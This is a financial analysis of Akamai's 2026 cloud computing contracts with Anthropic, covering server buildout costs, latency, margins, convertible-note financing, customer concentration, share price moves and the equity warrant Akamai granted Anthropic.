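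Buying early has a smaller cost even if everything goes well, because memory that arrives in December 2026 may sit in storage for a year or more. At an interest rate of 5%, a year's delay on $1.7 billion costs $85 million, so buying early saves money only if the price of memory would otherwise have risen by more than 5%. Buying early also narrows Akamai's choice of processors, because each generation works only with certain kinds of memory.

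But these costs are small compared with the cost of running out of memory, which could postpone about $140 million of revenue for each month of delay. Memory was so scarce in the autumn of 2026 that Akamai was probably right to buy early. The decision will look worse if prices drop sharply in 2027.

### Small network sites and large data centers

Akamai's network has 4,300 sites, according to FN2. Many are small groups of servers in buildings that belong to internet providers or other companies. This arrangement works well for content delivery. If one site fails or fills up, the network sends viewers to another.

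Building dedicated capacity for one customer differs from building a distributed network. The GPU cluster in Akamai's $200 million contract, for example, is in a single data center. Akamai said the customer also uses other services on its distributed platform.

Even Akamai's shared GPU service uses only a small part of the network. According to VectorShift's summary of Akamai's fourth-quarter 2025 results, the service has Nvidia GPUs in about 20 cities, although FN2 describes a plan to deploy GPUs "across 4,300 points of presence". The number of network sites is therefore a poor guide to where Akamai can offer serious computing.

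CPU servers are less demanding than GPU clusters. Divided equally, 55,000 servers would come to about 13 per site, and some sites could probably hold that many. But spreading them out would require Akamai to deliver, repair and protect Anthropic's machines in thousands of buildings, many with little spare room or power. Each site would also need copies of the software that sandboxes use. A large data center keeps the spare parts, technicians and stored files in one place.

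A large pool of servers is also easier to keep busy. Servers reserved for users in Madrid would be mostly idle at night, while a shared pool could run tasks for users in California. Akamai could send Californian tasks to Madrid, but the servers would then no longer be close to the users, and there would be little reason to spread them out.

Akamai has not published where it will put the servers for the September contract. Its new contracts for space and power suggest that most of them will go into a fairly small number of large data centers.

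### Which work needs to be near users?

Akamai presents its distributed infrastructure as part of what Anthropic is buying, according to Telecompaper. The company had been making a similar argument for a year. According to VectorShift's summary, in the third quarter of 2025 Akamai contrasted the centralized data centers where companies train models with the distributed computing it offered for conversational and agentic applications.

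The argument is stronger for conversation than for agents. During a coding task, the sandbox exchanges data mainly with the model, and the user may see only occasional updates. Suppose a user in Madrid gives Claude a task, and the model runs in a data center 6,000 km away. Light in optical fiber travels about 200 km per millisecond, so a round trip takes at least 60 milliseconds.

If the sandbox is beside the model, only the request and the final answer cross the ocean. Moving the sandbox to Madrid, closer to the user, makes the task slightly slower because each command and its result must cross too. For a task with 37 rounds, this adds at least 2.2 seconds.

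| CPU work | Communicates mostly with | Benefit from being near users |
|---|---|---|
| Running code and tests for an agent | The model | None, or a small loss |
| Background tasks that continue after the user leaves | The model | None |
| Training environments | The model being trained | None |
| Preparing training data | Storage | None |
| Searching the web | Other companies' websites | Little |
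| Showing a live preview of an app or a remote desktop | The user | Clear |
| Loading Claude's website and apps | The user | Clear, but ordinary content delivery can do much of it |

Nearby servers would help most with live previews. When a user scrolls through a web page that Claude has just built in its sandbox, every action may have to travel to the server and back, and users notice delays of more than about a tenth of a second. Anthropic would still not need thousands of sites, because a signal can travel to a server 1,000 km away and back in about 10 milliseconds. Data centers in a couple of dozen cities would be close enough for most users.

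Some customers also want their code and files to stay in a particular country or region. Akamai's experience in many countries could help Anthropic serve them. But serving them requires a suitable data center in each region, and the large cloud companies already have data centers in many of these regions.

Most of the likely uses of the September contract therefore gain little from Akamai's distributed network. Anthropic may value the network for a small share of its work, but the available servers, the price and Akamai's willingness to build for a single customer probably mattered more.

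### Delays on two other contracts

Akamai started signing large computing contracts in 2026 and has begun to deliver on them. Two of the first three were producing revenue by early November, and Leighton expected the third to start before the end of the year. The three were presumably the GPU cluster, the May contract with Anthropic and the contract for robotics development.

Akamai blamed its supply chain and other companies' data centers for delays that pushed about $30 million of revenue from two deals into 2027, and said it had resolved the problems. The sum is under 3% of Akamai's expected fourth-quarter revenue but 28% of Cloud Infrastructure Services' third-quarter revenue. Lincoln does not name the two deals. The May contract may be one of them, but The Next Web reported that Akamai expected only $20 million to $25 million from it in the fourth quarter, so at least $5 million would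 have to come from the other deal.

The missing $30 million suggests a delay of roughly one to two months. Two of the three large contracts were late, and together they would bring in an average of $17 million to $34 million a month, depending on which two they were. The delay could have been longer, because contracts often bring in less than their average at the start.

Similar problems could affect the September contract, which also depends on outside data centers and scarce parts. Even with a signed lease for every room, Akamai could receive some of them late. The explanation for the earlier problems comes from Akamai, which is responsible for the work, and no customer has publicly confirmed that those problems are over.

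Two late projects are too few to predict how a much larger one will go. Akamai has more than a year before the first service is due, and it started buying parts early. CPU servers need less power and cooling per cabinet than GPU servers, so more buildings can house them. But Akamai has never installed this much equipment for one customer.

The cost of a delay will depend on its cause. If Akamai divides the servers equally among five data centers and one opens two months late, the delay will postpone about $56 million of revenue. A shortage of a part that every server needs would delay all five.

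## What Akamai expects to earn and how it pays for the buildout

Akamai expects the large cloud contracts it signed in 2026 to earn a slightly higher profit margin than its current one, but it has to buy most of the equipment before the money comes in. The estimates it gave in November cover all these contracts together, but the September contract should bring in about three quarters of the revenue, so they are a fair guide to that contract.

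### Akamai's estimates

The contracts should bring in roughly $2.2 billion a year at full capacity, and Lincoln reports four estimates of what Akamai will earn on that revenue. The definitions below are the usual ones, and Akamai's own formulas may differ in detail.

| Measure | Meaning | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusted EBITDA margin | Profit as a share of revenue, before interest, tax, some other items and the cost of wearing out equipment | About 75% |
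| Non-GAAP operating margin | Profit as a share of revenue after the cost of wearing out equipment, but before interest, tax and some costs that US accounting rules (GAAP) include, such as paying employees in shares | About 30% |
| After-tax internal rate of return | The yearly interest rate at which Akamai's spending would have to grow to produce the same later payments | About 13% |
| Adjusted return on invested capital | Average yearly profit after tax, as a share of the money tied up in the contracts | 15% |

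The 75% margin is about twice the company-wide 37.8% reported in StockStory's *Akamai’s Q2 Earnings Call* (2026). Most of the difference arises because a business that rents out servers spends most of its money on the servers, whose cost EBITDA leaves out, while a security business spends heavily on engineers and salespeople, whose salaries reduce EBITDA. After depreciation, the new contracts' margin is only about five points above the 25% that Akamai as a whole earned in the third quarter.

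A 30% margin would also return Akamai to an earlier level. In late 2025 the company forecast a quarterly margin of 28% to 30%, already under some pressure from its AI buildout, according to VectorShift. McGowan expects the company-wide margin to fall by about another point in the first half of 2027, because Akamai will be paying for data centers before they earn anything. Lease accounting will lower the margin by another one to two points in 2027 but won't use any cash.

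Akamai looks considerably more profitable in its non-GAAP figures than under GAAP. Its non-GAAP net profit for the third quarter was $262 million, while dpa-AFX's *Akamai Technologies Inc Profit Drops In Q3* (2026) reports $117 million under GAAP. Stock-based pay probably explains much of the gap, and it should matter less for the new contracts because running servers takes relatively few people.

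The four estimates are consistent with each other. The gap between the 75% and 30% margins is 45% of revenue, or about $1 billion a year for wear on equipment. If Akamai spreads the cost over seven years, the equipment for all the contracts costs about $7 billion and is worth half that on average over the period. Operating profit would be $660 million a year, or about $520 million after US federal tax at 21%. That is a 15% return on the average value of $3.5 billion, which matches Akamai's estimate, and a 7.5% return on the full $7 billion.

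### A worked example

The table below applies the 75% margin to the September contract alone, assuming that revenue is spread evenly and the equipment lasts seven years. It leaves out the cost of Anthropic's warrant.

| One year at full capacity | Amount | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue from Anthropic | $1.66 billion | 100% |
| Rent, electricity, staff and other running costs | $0.41 billion | 25% |
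| Adjusted EBITDA | $1.24 billion | 75% |
| Wear on equipment ($5.5 billion over seven years) | $0.79 billion | 47% |
| Operating profit | $0.46 billion | 28% |

At full capacity, Akamai needs about 4.4 years to recover the $5.5 billion at $1.24 billion a year. If it averages half capacity in 2028 and runs at full capacity after that, it will recover the money around the end of 2032, more than six years after signing. Nearly all the profit comes in the last few years of the contract.

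After tax, the contract leaves Akamai about $1.15 billion a year. That is a return of roughly 12% if Akamai pays for all the equipment when service begins, or 11% if it pays for $1.7 billion of it a year early. Akamai's estimate of 13% covers all the 2026 contracts, and some of the smaller ones may have better terms for Akamai. McGowan said that many of the other large deals under discussion would earn significantly higher returns than Anthropic's, because those customers want less capacity or a shorter commitment.

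The contract requires far more equipment per dollar of revenue than Akamai's existing business does. Akamai will spend about $3.30 for each $1 of yearly revenue from Anthropic. In June, Akamai had $2.6 billion of property and equipment after depreciation, and revenue of about $4.4 billion a year, according to its *Form 10-Q* (2026). That is $0.60 of property and equipment for each $1 of yearly revenue, or $1.20 if the equipment originally cost twice its depreciated value.

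If Akamai spent $1 on equipment for each $1 of yearly revenue, with the same 75% margin, it would recover its money in 16 months and could accept customers who might leave after two years. At $3.30, it needs a customer who stays for most of the seven years.

### What could change the result

The next table changes one assumption at a time. Payback runs from the date Akamai buys the equipment, and the return is after tax.

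| Case | Operating margin | Payback | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| As planned | 28% | 4.4 years | 12% |
| All revenue arrives a year late | 28% | 5.4 years | 9% |
| Running costs are 20% higher | 23% | 4.7 years | 10% |
| Equipment costs 20% more | 18% | 5.3 years | 7% |
| Akamai has to replace the equipment after five years, at half the original price | 4% | 6.6 years | 2% |

The delay case overstates Akamai's return because it leaves out a year's rent for rooms full of idle servers. But a year's delay to everything is also unlikely. A two-month delay, closer to what happened with Akamai's earlier contracts, would lower the return by roughly half a percentage point.

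A 20% rise in the cost of all the equipment is also unlikely, because Akamai had already secured 70% of it as of November. If the other 30% became 20% more expensive, the extra $330 million would reduce the operating margin by about three points, even without the contract's price adjustment.

The life of the equipment matters most and will stay uncertain longest. The servers may run for longer or shorter than the period over which Akamai's accountants write them off. If the accountants wrote them off over five years but they ran for seven, the operating margin would be about 9% for the first five years and 75% for the last two. Investors might dislike the early results, but the contract would be just as good because the accounting schedule would have almost no effect on cash.

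If the servers had to be replaced after five years, Akamai would have only two years of Anthropic's payments left to cover the new ones. It could still rent out the new servers after those payments end, so a 2% return is pessimistic. Many companies run CPU servers for longer than five years, and servers that spend much of their time waiting for a model should not wear out unusually fast.

### Borrowing through convertible notes

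Akamai raised much of the money before it signed the September contract. It had about $1.7 billion in cash and securities at the end of March, according to VectorShift. On 22 May, two weeks after it disclosed the May contract, it borrowed $3.5 billion by selling convertible notes, half due in 2030 and half in 2032. It had planned to sell $2.6 billion, according to Akamai's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), so demand from investors was evidently strong.

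A convertible note is a loan that lets the lender profit if the borrower's stock rises far enough. The holder of a $1,000 Akamai note due in 2030 can eventually claim the value of 4.965 Akamai shares instead of the $1,000, which is worthwhile if the stock is above $201.41. At $250 a share, the note would be worth about $1,241. For the notes due in 2032, the threshold is $190.81. In return for this chance to profit, the lenders accepted an interest rate of zero.

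The loans cost Akamai a net $237 million, equivalent to about 1.4% a year, and left it with about $3.2 billion. It paid banks $894 million for hedges that offset the extra shares it might owe, and received $657 million for selling warrants, which are separate from Anthropic's. In the first half of 2026, Akamai earned more interest on its savings ($49 million) than it paid on its debts ($17 million), but this will change as it spends the savings on servers.

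Akamai now owes $7.64 billion on five sets of convertible notes:

| Due | Amount | Share price above which holders gain by converting |
|---|---|---|
| September 2027 | $1.15 billion | $116.18 |
| February 2029 | $1.27 billion | $126.31 |
| May 2030 | $1.75 billion | $201.41 |
| May 2032 | $1.75 billion | $190.81 |
| May 2033 | $1.73 billion | $93.01 |

Akamai must repay the original amount of these convertible notes in cash, even if a high share price leads holders to convert. It can use shares only for the value above that amount. Holders of the 2033 notes can demand early repayment in May 2031 if the shares are then below $93.01, as they were in November 2026.

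Akamai also has a $1 billion bank credit line, which it had not used as of June. The banks limit Akamai's debt to a multiple of its yearly profit, and in May they raised that limit to 4.75 times for the periods ending in June and September 2026. Akamai's notes equal about 4.6 times its annualized second-quarter adjusted EBITDA, which probably explains why it asked for the change. The banks may calculate the ratio differently, for example by subtracting some of Akamai's cash. The May change doesn't cover the period ending in December, so Akamai may need higher profits or another amendment to keep the line available.

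### Can Akamai pay for everything through 2028?

Akamai plans to pay for its expansion through 2028, and repay the notes due in 2027, mainly with existing cash and cash from its operations. McGowan did not rule out borrowing more. Spending rises very quickly at first, and Akamai expects its capital expenditure in the fourth quarter of 2026 to be more than twice its revenue for the quarter.

A rough budget from July 2026 to the end of 2028 shows how tight the plan is.

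| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Cash and securities at the end of June 2026 | $4.6 billion |
| Cash from the business, at the rate of the first half of 2026 | $3.2 billion |
| Extra cash from the new contracts | $1.8 billion |
| **Total available** | **$9.6 billion** |
| Capital expenditure in the second half of 2026 | $3.0 billion |
| Rest of the $5.5 billion for the September contract | $3.8 billion |
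| Other capital expenditure in 2027 and 2028 | $2.0 billion |
| Notes due in September 2027 | $1.2 billion |
| Purchase of LayerX, a security company, in July 2026 | $0.2 billion |
| **Total needed** | **$10.2 billion** |

The estimate of extra cash is based on the new contracts bringing in $0.7 billion in 2027 and $1.7 billion in 2028, with a 75% margin. The $2.0 billion for other equipment is a guess based on Akamai's spending in early 2026, before the buildout accelerated. A change in either estimate could easily eliminate the $0.6 billion gap or double it.

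The credit line could cover a gap of that size, if the banks' debt limit allows it, but it expires in November 2028, three months before the next notes fall due. Akamai could also buy back fewer shares. It spent $616 million on buybacks in the first half of 2026, and the budget above leaves no money for more. Akamai can therefore probably afford the September contract, but new contracts on the same scale would require more borrowing. A delay in the new revenue would also make borrowing more likely.

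### One very large customer

Anthropic will pay Akamai about $1.9 billion a year once both of its contracts are at full capacity. Akamai expects its 2028 revenue to exceed $7 billion, and Anthropic's annual payments would equal about 27% of that $7 billion. Anthropic would account for roughly 70% of Akamai's cloud infrastructure revenue, unless other customers' use grows substantially.

The Next Web argued in May that a seven-year contract lets Akamai predict its revenue further ahead than content delivery did, because delivery customers sign shorter contracts and keep pushing prices down. Anthropic, which has committed to stay until the mid-2030s, is in one way more dependable than hundreds of customers that can leave next year.

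But hundreds of customers are unlikely to leave together, and losing one wouldn't leave Akamai with billions of dollars of unused equipment. Nordqvist warned that the buildout could overwhelm Akamai's returns if Akamai doesn't turn the commitment into revenue. Anthropic has enough cash to pay Akamai for years, so the greater danger comes later, if the AI business shrinks or a serious outage lets Anthropic end a project plan.

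If Anthropic left at the end of 2030, after two years at full capacity and one at half, Akamai would have recovered about $3.1 billion of its $5.5 billion. If it then rented all the servers to other customers for 40% less, it would take in about $1 billion a year. That would leave $580 million after running costs, which is less than the $790 million of yearly depreciation on the equipment. Akamai would lose about $200 million a year instead of making the $460 million it should have earned from the contract.

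The swing of about $660 million a year would hurt a company with a non-GAAP operating profit of around $1.1 billion in 2026, but would not by itself make Akamai insolvent. The timing of its debts could make things worse. A few months later, holders of the 2033 notes could demand $1.73 billion if the share price was low, as it likely would be after Akamai lost its largest customer.

Other AI companies might readily take the servers if Anthropic left over a dispute with Akamai, but if it left because demand for agents had fallen, even a 40% discount might not attract them. Depending on Anthropic is therefore a serious risk mainly in a general AI slump. Signing up more AI companies would do little to protect Akamai from such a slump, and its security business would probably help more.

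### Share price and analysts' reactions

Investors greeted both contracts with large jumps in Akamai's share price, and in both cases the gains disappeared within months.

| Date (2026) | Share price | Event |
|---|---|---|
| January to March | $105, the average Akamai paid for its own shares | Before the May contract |
| April to June | $135, the same average | May contract, with a 27% rise on 8 May |
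| 7 August | $110.50 | Down 7.4% after second-quarter results |
| 24 September | About $111 | Last close before news of the September contract |
| 25 September, morning | $127.49 | Up 15% |
| 5 November | $77.84 | Day of the third-quarter results |
| 6 November | $83.09 | Up 6.7% |
| 9 November | About $81 | A further cut in one analyst's price target |

StockStory's *Why Akamai (AKAM) Shares Are Trading Lower Today* (2026) attributed the August fall to shrinking margins and a weak forecast for the next quarter, so it had little to do with Anthropic. The September rise was clearly a reaction to Akamai's own news. Moadel (2026), in *Akamai Surges 15% on $11.6B Anthropic Cloud Deal*, compared Akamai with two other cloud companies, CoreWeave and Cloudflare, which each rose only 1%. Akamai's shares first rose more than 20% in evening trading, Riley reported, and part of that gain was gone by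 morning.

Akamai's share price also rose more than the contract seems to justify. A 15% rise added about $2.4 billion to the company's market value, but in the worked example, an investor who wants a 10% annual return should value the contract at only about $0.4 billion above the cost of the equipment. Investors may have expected better margins than Akamai later announced. They may also have hoped that Anthropic would take the further $9 billion, or that other AI companies would follow it.

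By 5 November the shares were 39% below their price on the morning of 25 September and about 30% below their price before the announcement. The fall also includes changes in the wider market and in investors' view of Akamai's other businesses, so it doesn't show that they had come to see the contract as harmful. The rise on 6 November is as hard to interpret. Akamai had just given its estimates of the contracts' returns, but it had also reported higher earnings per share than analysts expected and forecast that cloud infrastructure revenue would more than double in 2027.

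Analysts disagree widely about what Akamai is worth. Between 6 and 9 November, five of them published price targets, which are estimates of a future share price. *Akamai Technologies (NASDAQ:AKAM) Stock Price Target Lowered at KeyCorp* (Ryder, 2026) and *Akamai Technologies (NASDAQ:AKAM) Shares Gap Down on Analyst Downgrade* (Kearing, 2026) give the figures.

| Firm | Rating | Earlier target | New target |
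|---|---|---|---|
| UBS | Neutral | $100 | $90 |
| Baird | Neutral | $140 | $92 |
| Scotiabank | Favorable | $180 | $120 |
| Evercore | Favorable | Not given | $150 |
| KeyCorp | Favorable | $195 | $175 |

The highest price target is almost twice the lowest. Of the 25 ratings that Kearing counts, 14 recommend buying, nine holding and two selling. Neither article gives the analysts' reasons, so it's unclear how many of them worry about Akamai's dependence on Anthropic. The average target fell from $146 just before the results (Garza, 2026, *Akamai Technologies, Inc. (NASDAQ:AKAM) Stock Has Consensus Target Price of $146.00*) to about $138 on 9 November, still about 70% above the share price. Part of that gap probably exists because the average includes targets that analysts set before the shares fell.

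The share price affects the buildout mainly if Akamai has to borrow again. In May, each $1,000 it borrowed gave lenders a claim on about five shares. If the threshold on a new note were $120, each $1,000 would give them a claim on more than eight, and Akamai would have to pay for larger hedges or accept more dilution.

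## The warrant that could make Anthropic a shareholder in Akamai

On 18 September 2026, six days before the companies announced the September contract, Akamai issued Anthropic a warrant, the right to buy new Akamai shares at a fixed price. Anthropic can buy up to 387,051 preferred shares, which convert into 7,741,020 common shares, the kind that trade on the stock exchange. The warrant lasts until September 2033. Novaknown reported that Akamai had never before included a warrant in a cloud deal with a customer.

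The exercise price is $111.33 per common share. *What the Next Billion Costs* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) explains, based on the filed agreement, that this was the average market price over the previous 30 trading days, weighted by trading volume. Anthropic therefore received no initial discount on the shares, and it profits only if Akamai's share price rises above $111.33. Buying all the shares covered by the warrant would cost Anthropic about $862 million.

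### Shares without votes

The Series B preferred stock that Anthropic can buy is much like common stock. Each preferred share receives the same dividends as 20 common shares, and the same payout if Akamai is wound up, but it has no vote. Other preferred stock often has a fixed dividend and a claim that ranks ahead of common stock.

Anthropic cannot convert the preferred shares into common stock while it or a wholly owned subsidiary holds them. If it sells them to an outsider, each preferred share automatically becomes 20 common shares with normal voting rights. Because the buyer gets ordinary shares, Anthropic should be able to sell at close to the market price. The agreement restricts sales to competitors, but Akamai redacted the definition of "competitor" from the public version.

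The published accounts do not explain why the shares would carry no vote. One likely reason is that Akamai wants to sell computing to other AI companies, which might hesitate to buy if Anthropic, their rival, could vote at Akamai's annual meeting. Non-voting shares also avoid some paperwork. In the US, an investor that acquires more than 5% of a listed company's voting shares must publicly report its stake, and a large purchase of voting shares can require advance notice to the competition authorities.

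Anthropic has a similar arrangement with its own investors. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its Class N shares are held mainly by strategic business partners, have no vote, and generally convert into voting shares when sold to an unaffiliated buyer.

### Four vesting steps

Anthropic has to earn the right to use the warrant in four steps. The percentages in the fourth column come from Cape Fear Advisors, which divided the shares by the number of shares outstanding listed on the cover of Akamai's June-quarter report. The percentages in the last column include the new shares in Akamai's total.

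| What Anthropic has to do | Common shares earned | Running total | Share of existing stock | Share after the new stock is issued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make its first payment under Project Plan 3 | 3,096,408 | 3,096,408 | 2.15% | 2.1% |
| Commit a further $3 billion | 1,548,204 | 4,644,612 | 3.23% | 3.1% |
| Commit a further $6 billion in total | 1,548,204 | 6,192,816 | 4.30% | 4.1% |
| Commit a further $9 billion in total | 1,548,204 | 7,741,020 | 5.38% | 5.1% |

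Akamai's description of the stake as about 5% is accurate on either basis, and also for an earlier share count. In its annual report, Akamai (2026) gave 144,888,114 shares outstanding on 16 February, and the full warrant equals 5.34% of that number. The warrant covers a fixed number of shares, so the percentage will change as Akamai's share count changes. If Akamai bought back a tenth of its stock, the full warrant would give Anthropic about 5.6% of the company.

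Any payment under Project Plan 3, however small, triggers the first step. This will probably happen when service begins in late 2027, unless the plan requires Anthropic to pay in advance. By then, Anthropic will have earned 40% of the warrant while nearly all of the $11.6 billion is still unpaid.

According to Cape Fear Advisors, the companies signed two project plans, including Project Plan 3, on the day Akamai issued the warrant. The $11.6 billion covers both plans.

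The three later steps depend on new commitments, so each can vest before Anthropic pays anything toward those commitments. They also give Anthropic more shares per dollar, 516,068 for each further $1 billion it commits, compared with about 267,000 for each $1 billion of its original commitment. Akamai evidently wanted the warrant to encourage Anthropic to commit to more spending. But Akamai's revenue outlook for 2028 includes no such orders, Lincoln reported, and without them Anthropic can get only the first step's shares, about 2% of the company.

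### If Anthropic does not pay

If Anthropic fails to pay the full amount due, Akamai can reclaim the part of the warrant that relates to the unpaid money, even if Anthropic has already exercised that part and received the shares. Cape Fear Advisors found this clause in the warrant agreement and noted that Akamai's summary leaves it out. No more of the warrant vests while the money is overdue.

Anthropic gets no compensation for the shares it surrenders, so it would apparently also lose the exercise price it paid for them, $345 million for the first step. The clause also covers preferred shares that have already converted to common stock. It is unclear how that would work, because the shares convert when an outside buyer acquires them, and few buyers would accept stock that Akamai might cancel over someone else's debt.

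Akamai cannot reclaim anything while the companies are disputing a bill in good faith, and it must first give Anthropic written notice and time to pay. Akamai redacted the length of that period.

The clause applies only if money is overdue, so Anthropic would presumably keep the first step if it properly ended a project plan after a material outage. It would lose any part that had not yet vested.

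The threat of losing the warrant would also be weakest in a general AI slump, when Akamai would most need it to keep Anthropic paying. Akamai's share price would probably be far below $111.33, so Anthropic would lose very little by giving up the right to buy at that price.

### What Anthropic would gain by exercising

The gain from exercising is simple to calculate:

gain = vested shares × (share price − $111.33)

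The gain never falls below zero, because Anthropic does not have to exercise the warrant. The table compares the gain with what Anthropic must spend to earn it, which is $11.6 billion for the first step and $20.6 billion for the whole warrant.

| Akamai's share price | Gain on the first step | Share of $11.6 billion | Gain on the whole warrant | Share of $20.6 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $81 (9 November 2026) | $0 | 0% | $0 | 0% |
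| $120 | $27 million | 0.2% | $67 million | 0.3% |
| $150 | $120 million | 1.0% | $299 million | 1.5% |
| $200 | $275 million | 2.4% | $686 million | 3.3% |
| $250 | $429 million | 3.7% | $1,073 million | 5.2% |

The shares would have to rise 37% from $81 before exercising the warrant made sense. If they reached $138, the analysts' average target in November, the first step would bring Anthropic $83 million.

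The gain has no reported upper limit. But for the first step to be worth 5% of the original commitment, Akamai's shares would have to reach about $299, well above the highest price target published in November.

### Why the warrant is worth more than the gain

A warrant that would bring no gain today can still be valuable, because the share price may rise before the warrant expires. Suppose a share costs $111.33 now and is equally likely to cost $60 or $180 in 2033. Exercising the warrant today would gain nothing, while waiting would gain either nothing or $68.67, an average of about $34. Someone who owned the share could lose about $51, but the warrant holder can let the warrant expire.

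Investors often estimate this value with the Black–Scholes formula, which uses the share price, the exercise price, the time left, an interest rate and how much the share price usually swings. Assuming swings of 40% a year and interest of 4%, the right to buy one Akamai share at $111.33 was worth about $54 when Akamai issued the warrant. That made the first step worth about $168 million and the whole warrant about $420 million. Swings of 30% would give $45 a share, and 50% would give $62.

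At a share price of $81, the same formula gives about $32 a share, or $98 million for the first step. These figures assume that Anthropic earns the shares and that Akamai pays no dividends. The estimate for the whole warrant is therefore too high unless Anthropic is sure to commit the further $9 billion.

The formula also gives Anthropic a reason to wait. If Akamai's share price were $150, exercising the warrant would gain Anthropic $38.67 a share, while an unexercised warrant with seven years left would be worth about $86 a share. The difference shrinks as the expiry date approaches. Exercising early would also tie up Anthropic's cash and expose it to a fall in the share price, without giving it a vote. Unless Akamai starts paying large dividends, Anthropic will probably not become a shareholder until shortly before September 2033, and only if the share price is high enough then.

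The $862 million would cover about 16% of the cost of the servers for the September contract, but Akamai would receive it years after paying for them.

### Dilution

Akamai would create new shares for Anthropic, so each existing share would represent a smaller part of the company. An investor who owned 1% of Akamai before Anthropic exercised the full warrant would own 0.95% afterward.

The investor's loss is smaller than that suggests, because Akamai receives cash for the new shares. At $150 a share, Akamai's existing shares, about 144.9 million, would be worth $21.7 billion. Anthropic would pay $862 million for 7.7 million new shares. The company would then be worth $22.6 billion, or about $148 a share, so existing shareholders would lose about 1.3%. This assumes that investors had not already lowered the price in anticipation of the new shares.

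Earnings per share would fall for the same reason. Akamai's third-quarter GAAP profit of $117 million came to $0.77 a share, dpa-AFX reported. That implies about 152 million shares, including some that Akamai may have to issue to employees and lenders. Another 7.7 million shares would reduce earnings to $0.73 a share.

Accountants calculate less dilution from warrants because they assume that the company spends the exercise money buying back its own shares at the market price. At $150 a share, Akamai could buy back 5.7 million of the 7.7 million new shares, and earnings would be $0.76 a share. At $81, the warrant doesn't affect the calculation, because nobody would exercise it.

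Akamai regularly buys back its own shares, including roughly 5 million in the first half of 2026. At that pace, it could offset the whole warrant in less than a year if it had the cash to spare.

### How the warrant reduces Akamai's revenue

US accounting rules generally treat shares or warrants that a supplier gives a customer as a price reduction, unless the customer provides something separate in return, such as advertising. The supplier estimates their value on the day it grants them and subtracts that amount from its revenue as it delivers the service. Later changes in the share price normally do not alter the amount.

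If Akamai valued the first step at $168 million and spread it evenly over the contract, it would subtract $24 million a year from revenue. This would lower its average yearly revenue from the September contract from $1.66 billion to $1.63 billion. In the earlier worked example, the operating margin would fall from about 28% to 27%. The subtraction uses no cash, and Akamai might leave it out of the adjusted margins it presents to investors.

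Akamai gave no value for the warrant when it disclosed the terms, according to Cape Fear Advisors, and Lincoln's account of the November earnings call does not include one. The $168 million is therefore only a rough guide. In any case, Akamai would have had little reason to reduce its third-quarter revenue, because the quarter ended 12 days after Akamai issued the warrant and long before service begins.

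Under US accounting rules that take effect for Akamai in 2027, it also has to judge whether Anthropic will probably meet the purchase targets attached to the later steps. Akamai's forecast includes no expansion orders, which suggests that it will count only the first step for now.

The reduction can take years to appear. Cape Fear Advisors describes another seller that gave its customer $350 million in equity and, nine months later, had not yet recorded $349 million of it on its income statement. CoreWeave, which rents out GPUs, agreed to give OpenAI the same amount in stock in 2025 along with an $11.9 billion contract. If this is the same deal, the equity equaled 2.9% of the contract, about twice the estimate for Anthropic's first step.

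### AMD's warrants for OpenAI and Meta

AMD granted the best-known customer warrants in AI, one to OpenAI in October 2025 and another to Meta in February 2026. Each came with an agreement to buy up to 6 gigawatts of GPUs, measured by the power they need.

| | Anthropic, from Akamai | OpenAI, from AMD | Meta, from AMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | September 2026 | October 2025 | February 2026 |
| Maximum shares | 7.7 million | 160 million | 160 million |
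| Share of the supplier | About 5% | About 10% | About 10% |
| Exercise price | $111.33 | $0.01 | $0.01 |
| Cost of exercising in full | $862 million | $1.6 million | $1.6 million |
| Purchases that count | A first payment, then new commitments | GPUs, up to 6 gigawatts | GPUs, up to 6 gigawatts |
| Other conditions | Akamai can reclaim shares if Anthropic does not pay | AMD share price targets, technical and commercial milestones | AMD share price targets, technical and commercial milestones |

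The exercise price makes the largest difference. AMD's warrants have an exercise price of one cent, so they are almost gifts of stock. If AMD and Akamai shares both traded at $200, each vested share would be worth $199.99 to OpenAI and $88.67 to Anthropic. With a one-cent exercise price, Akamai's full warrant would have been worth about $862 million at the start, roughly twice the $420 million estimated above.

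AMD instead protects its shareholders by letting some of the shares vest only if its share price reaches certain targets. The last part of OpenAI's warrant vests only if the price reaches $600, more than three times what it was just before the deal. Under both designs, the customer gains mainly when the supplier's other shareholders have also gained, but AMD's customers receive the full value of each vested share, while Anthropic receives only the increase above $111.33.

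AMD sets stricter purchase conditions than Akamai. Its customers have to take large quantities of GPUs, and the first part of OpenAI's warrant depends on the first gigawatt. Anthropic can earn the later parts of its warrant by signing a commitment, although Akamai can reclaim the shares if Anthropic does not pay.

OpenAI's warrant for AMD shares could also be worth far more than Anthropic's for Akamai shares. At $600 a share, OpenAI's full warrant would be worth $96 billion. AMD's executives expected more than $100 billion of new revenue over four years from OpenAI and other customers the deal would attract. If everything went well, OpenAI could in principle pay for most of its AMD chips by selling AMD shares.

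### Is this circular financing?

AMD's deals are among those that critics call circular. In a circular deal, a supplier gives its customer money or shares, and the customer places a large order with the supplier. The order raises the supplier's sales and share price, which makes the customer's stake more valuable and helps both companies raise more money. The sales look like independent demand, although the supplier has partly paid for them. Critics often cite Nvidia's plan, announced in September 2025, to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, a large buyer of its chips.

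Novaknown called the Akamai deal a particularly direct version of these arrangements because Anthropic's stake grows as it buys more. Cape Fear Advisors wrote that Anthropic "had to be paid to commit". It compared the contract with Anthropic's SpaceX arrangement, which came with no equity even though it costs about $15 billion a year, nine times as much as the Akamai contract. Either side can leave the SpaceX arrangement at short notice, so Cape Fear Advisors concluded that the equity depends on the length of the commitment rather than its size.

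But two contracts are a small sample. Anthropic also made long commitments to Google and Amazon, and the accounts of those deals mention no warrant for Anthropic. Akamai may have been more eager for the order than the larger companies were. Leighton gave a vaguer reason for the warrant: "It helps bring the companies together."

The main reply to the critics is that Anthropic pays Akamai in cash and Akamai gives Anthropic no money to spend, so the warrant is a modest discount. The numbers mostly support this view. If Anthropic exercised the first step at $150 a share and sold the stock, its $120 million profit would cover about 26 days of the contract's average cost. Akamai's shares would have to reach about $3,860, almost 48 times their price on 9 November, for the profit to cover the whole $11.6 billion.

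The warrant also gives Anthropic little reason to order servers it doesn't need. If Akamai's shares cost $150 and Anthropic's last $3 billion order raised them by 15%, as the original announcement did, Anthropic's gain on the warrant would grow by about $234 million, including the newly vested shares. That is about 8% of the order's price, so Anthropic would still lose heavily if it had no use for the servers.

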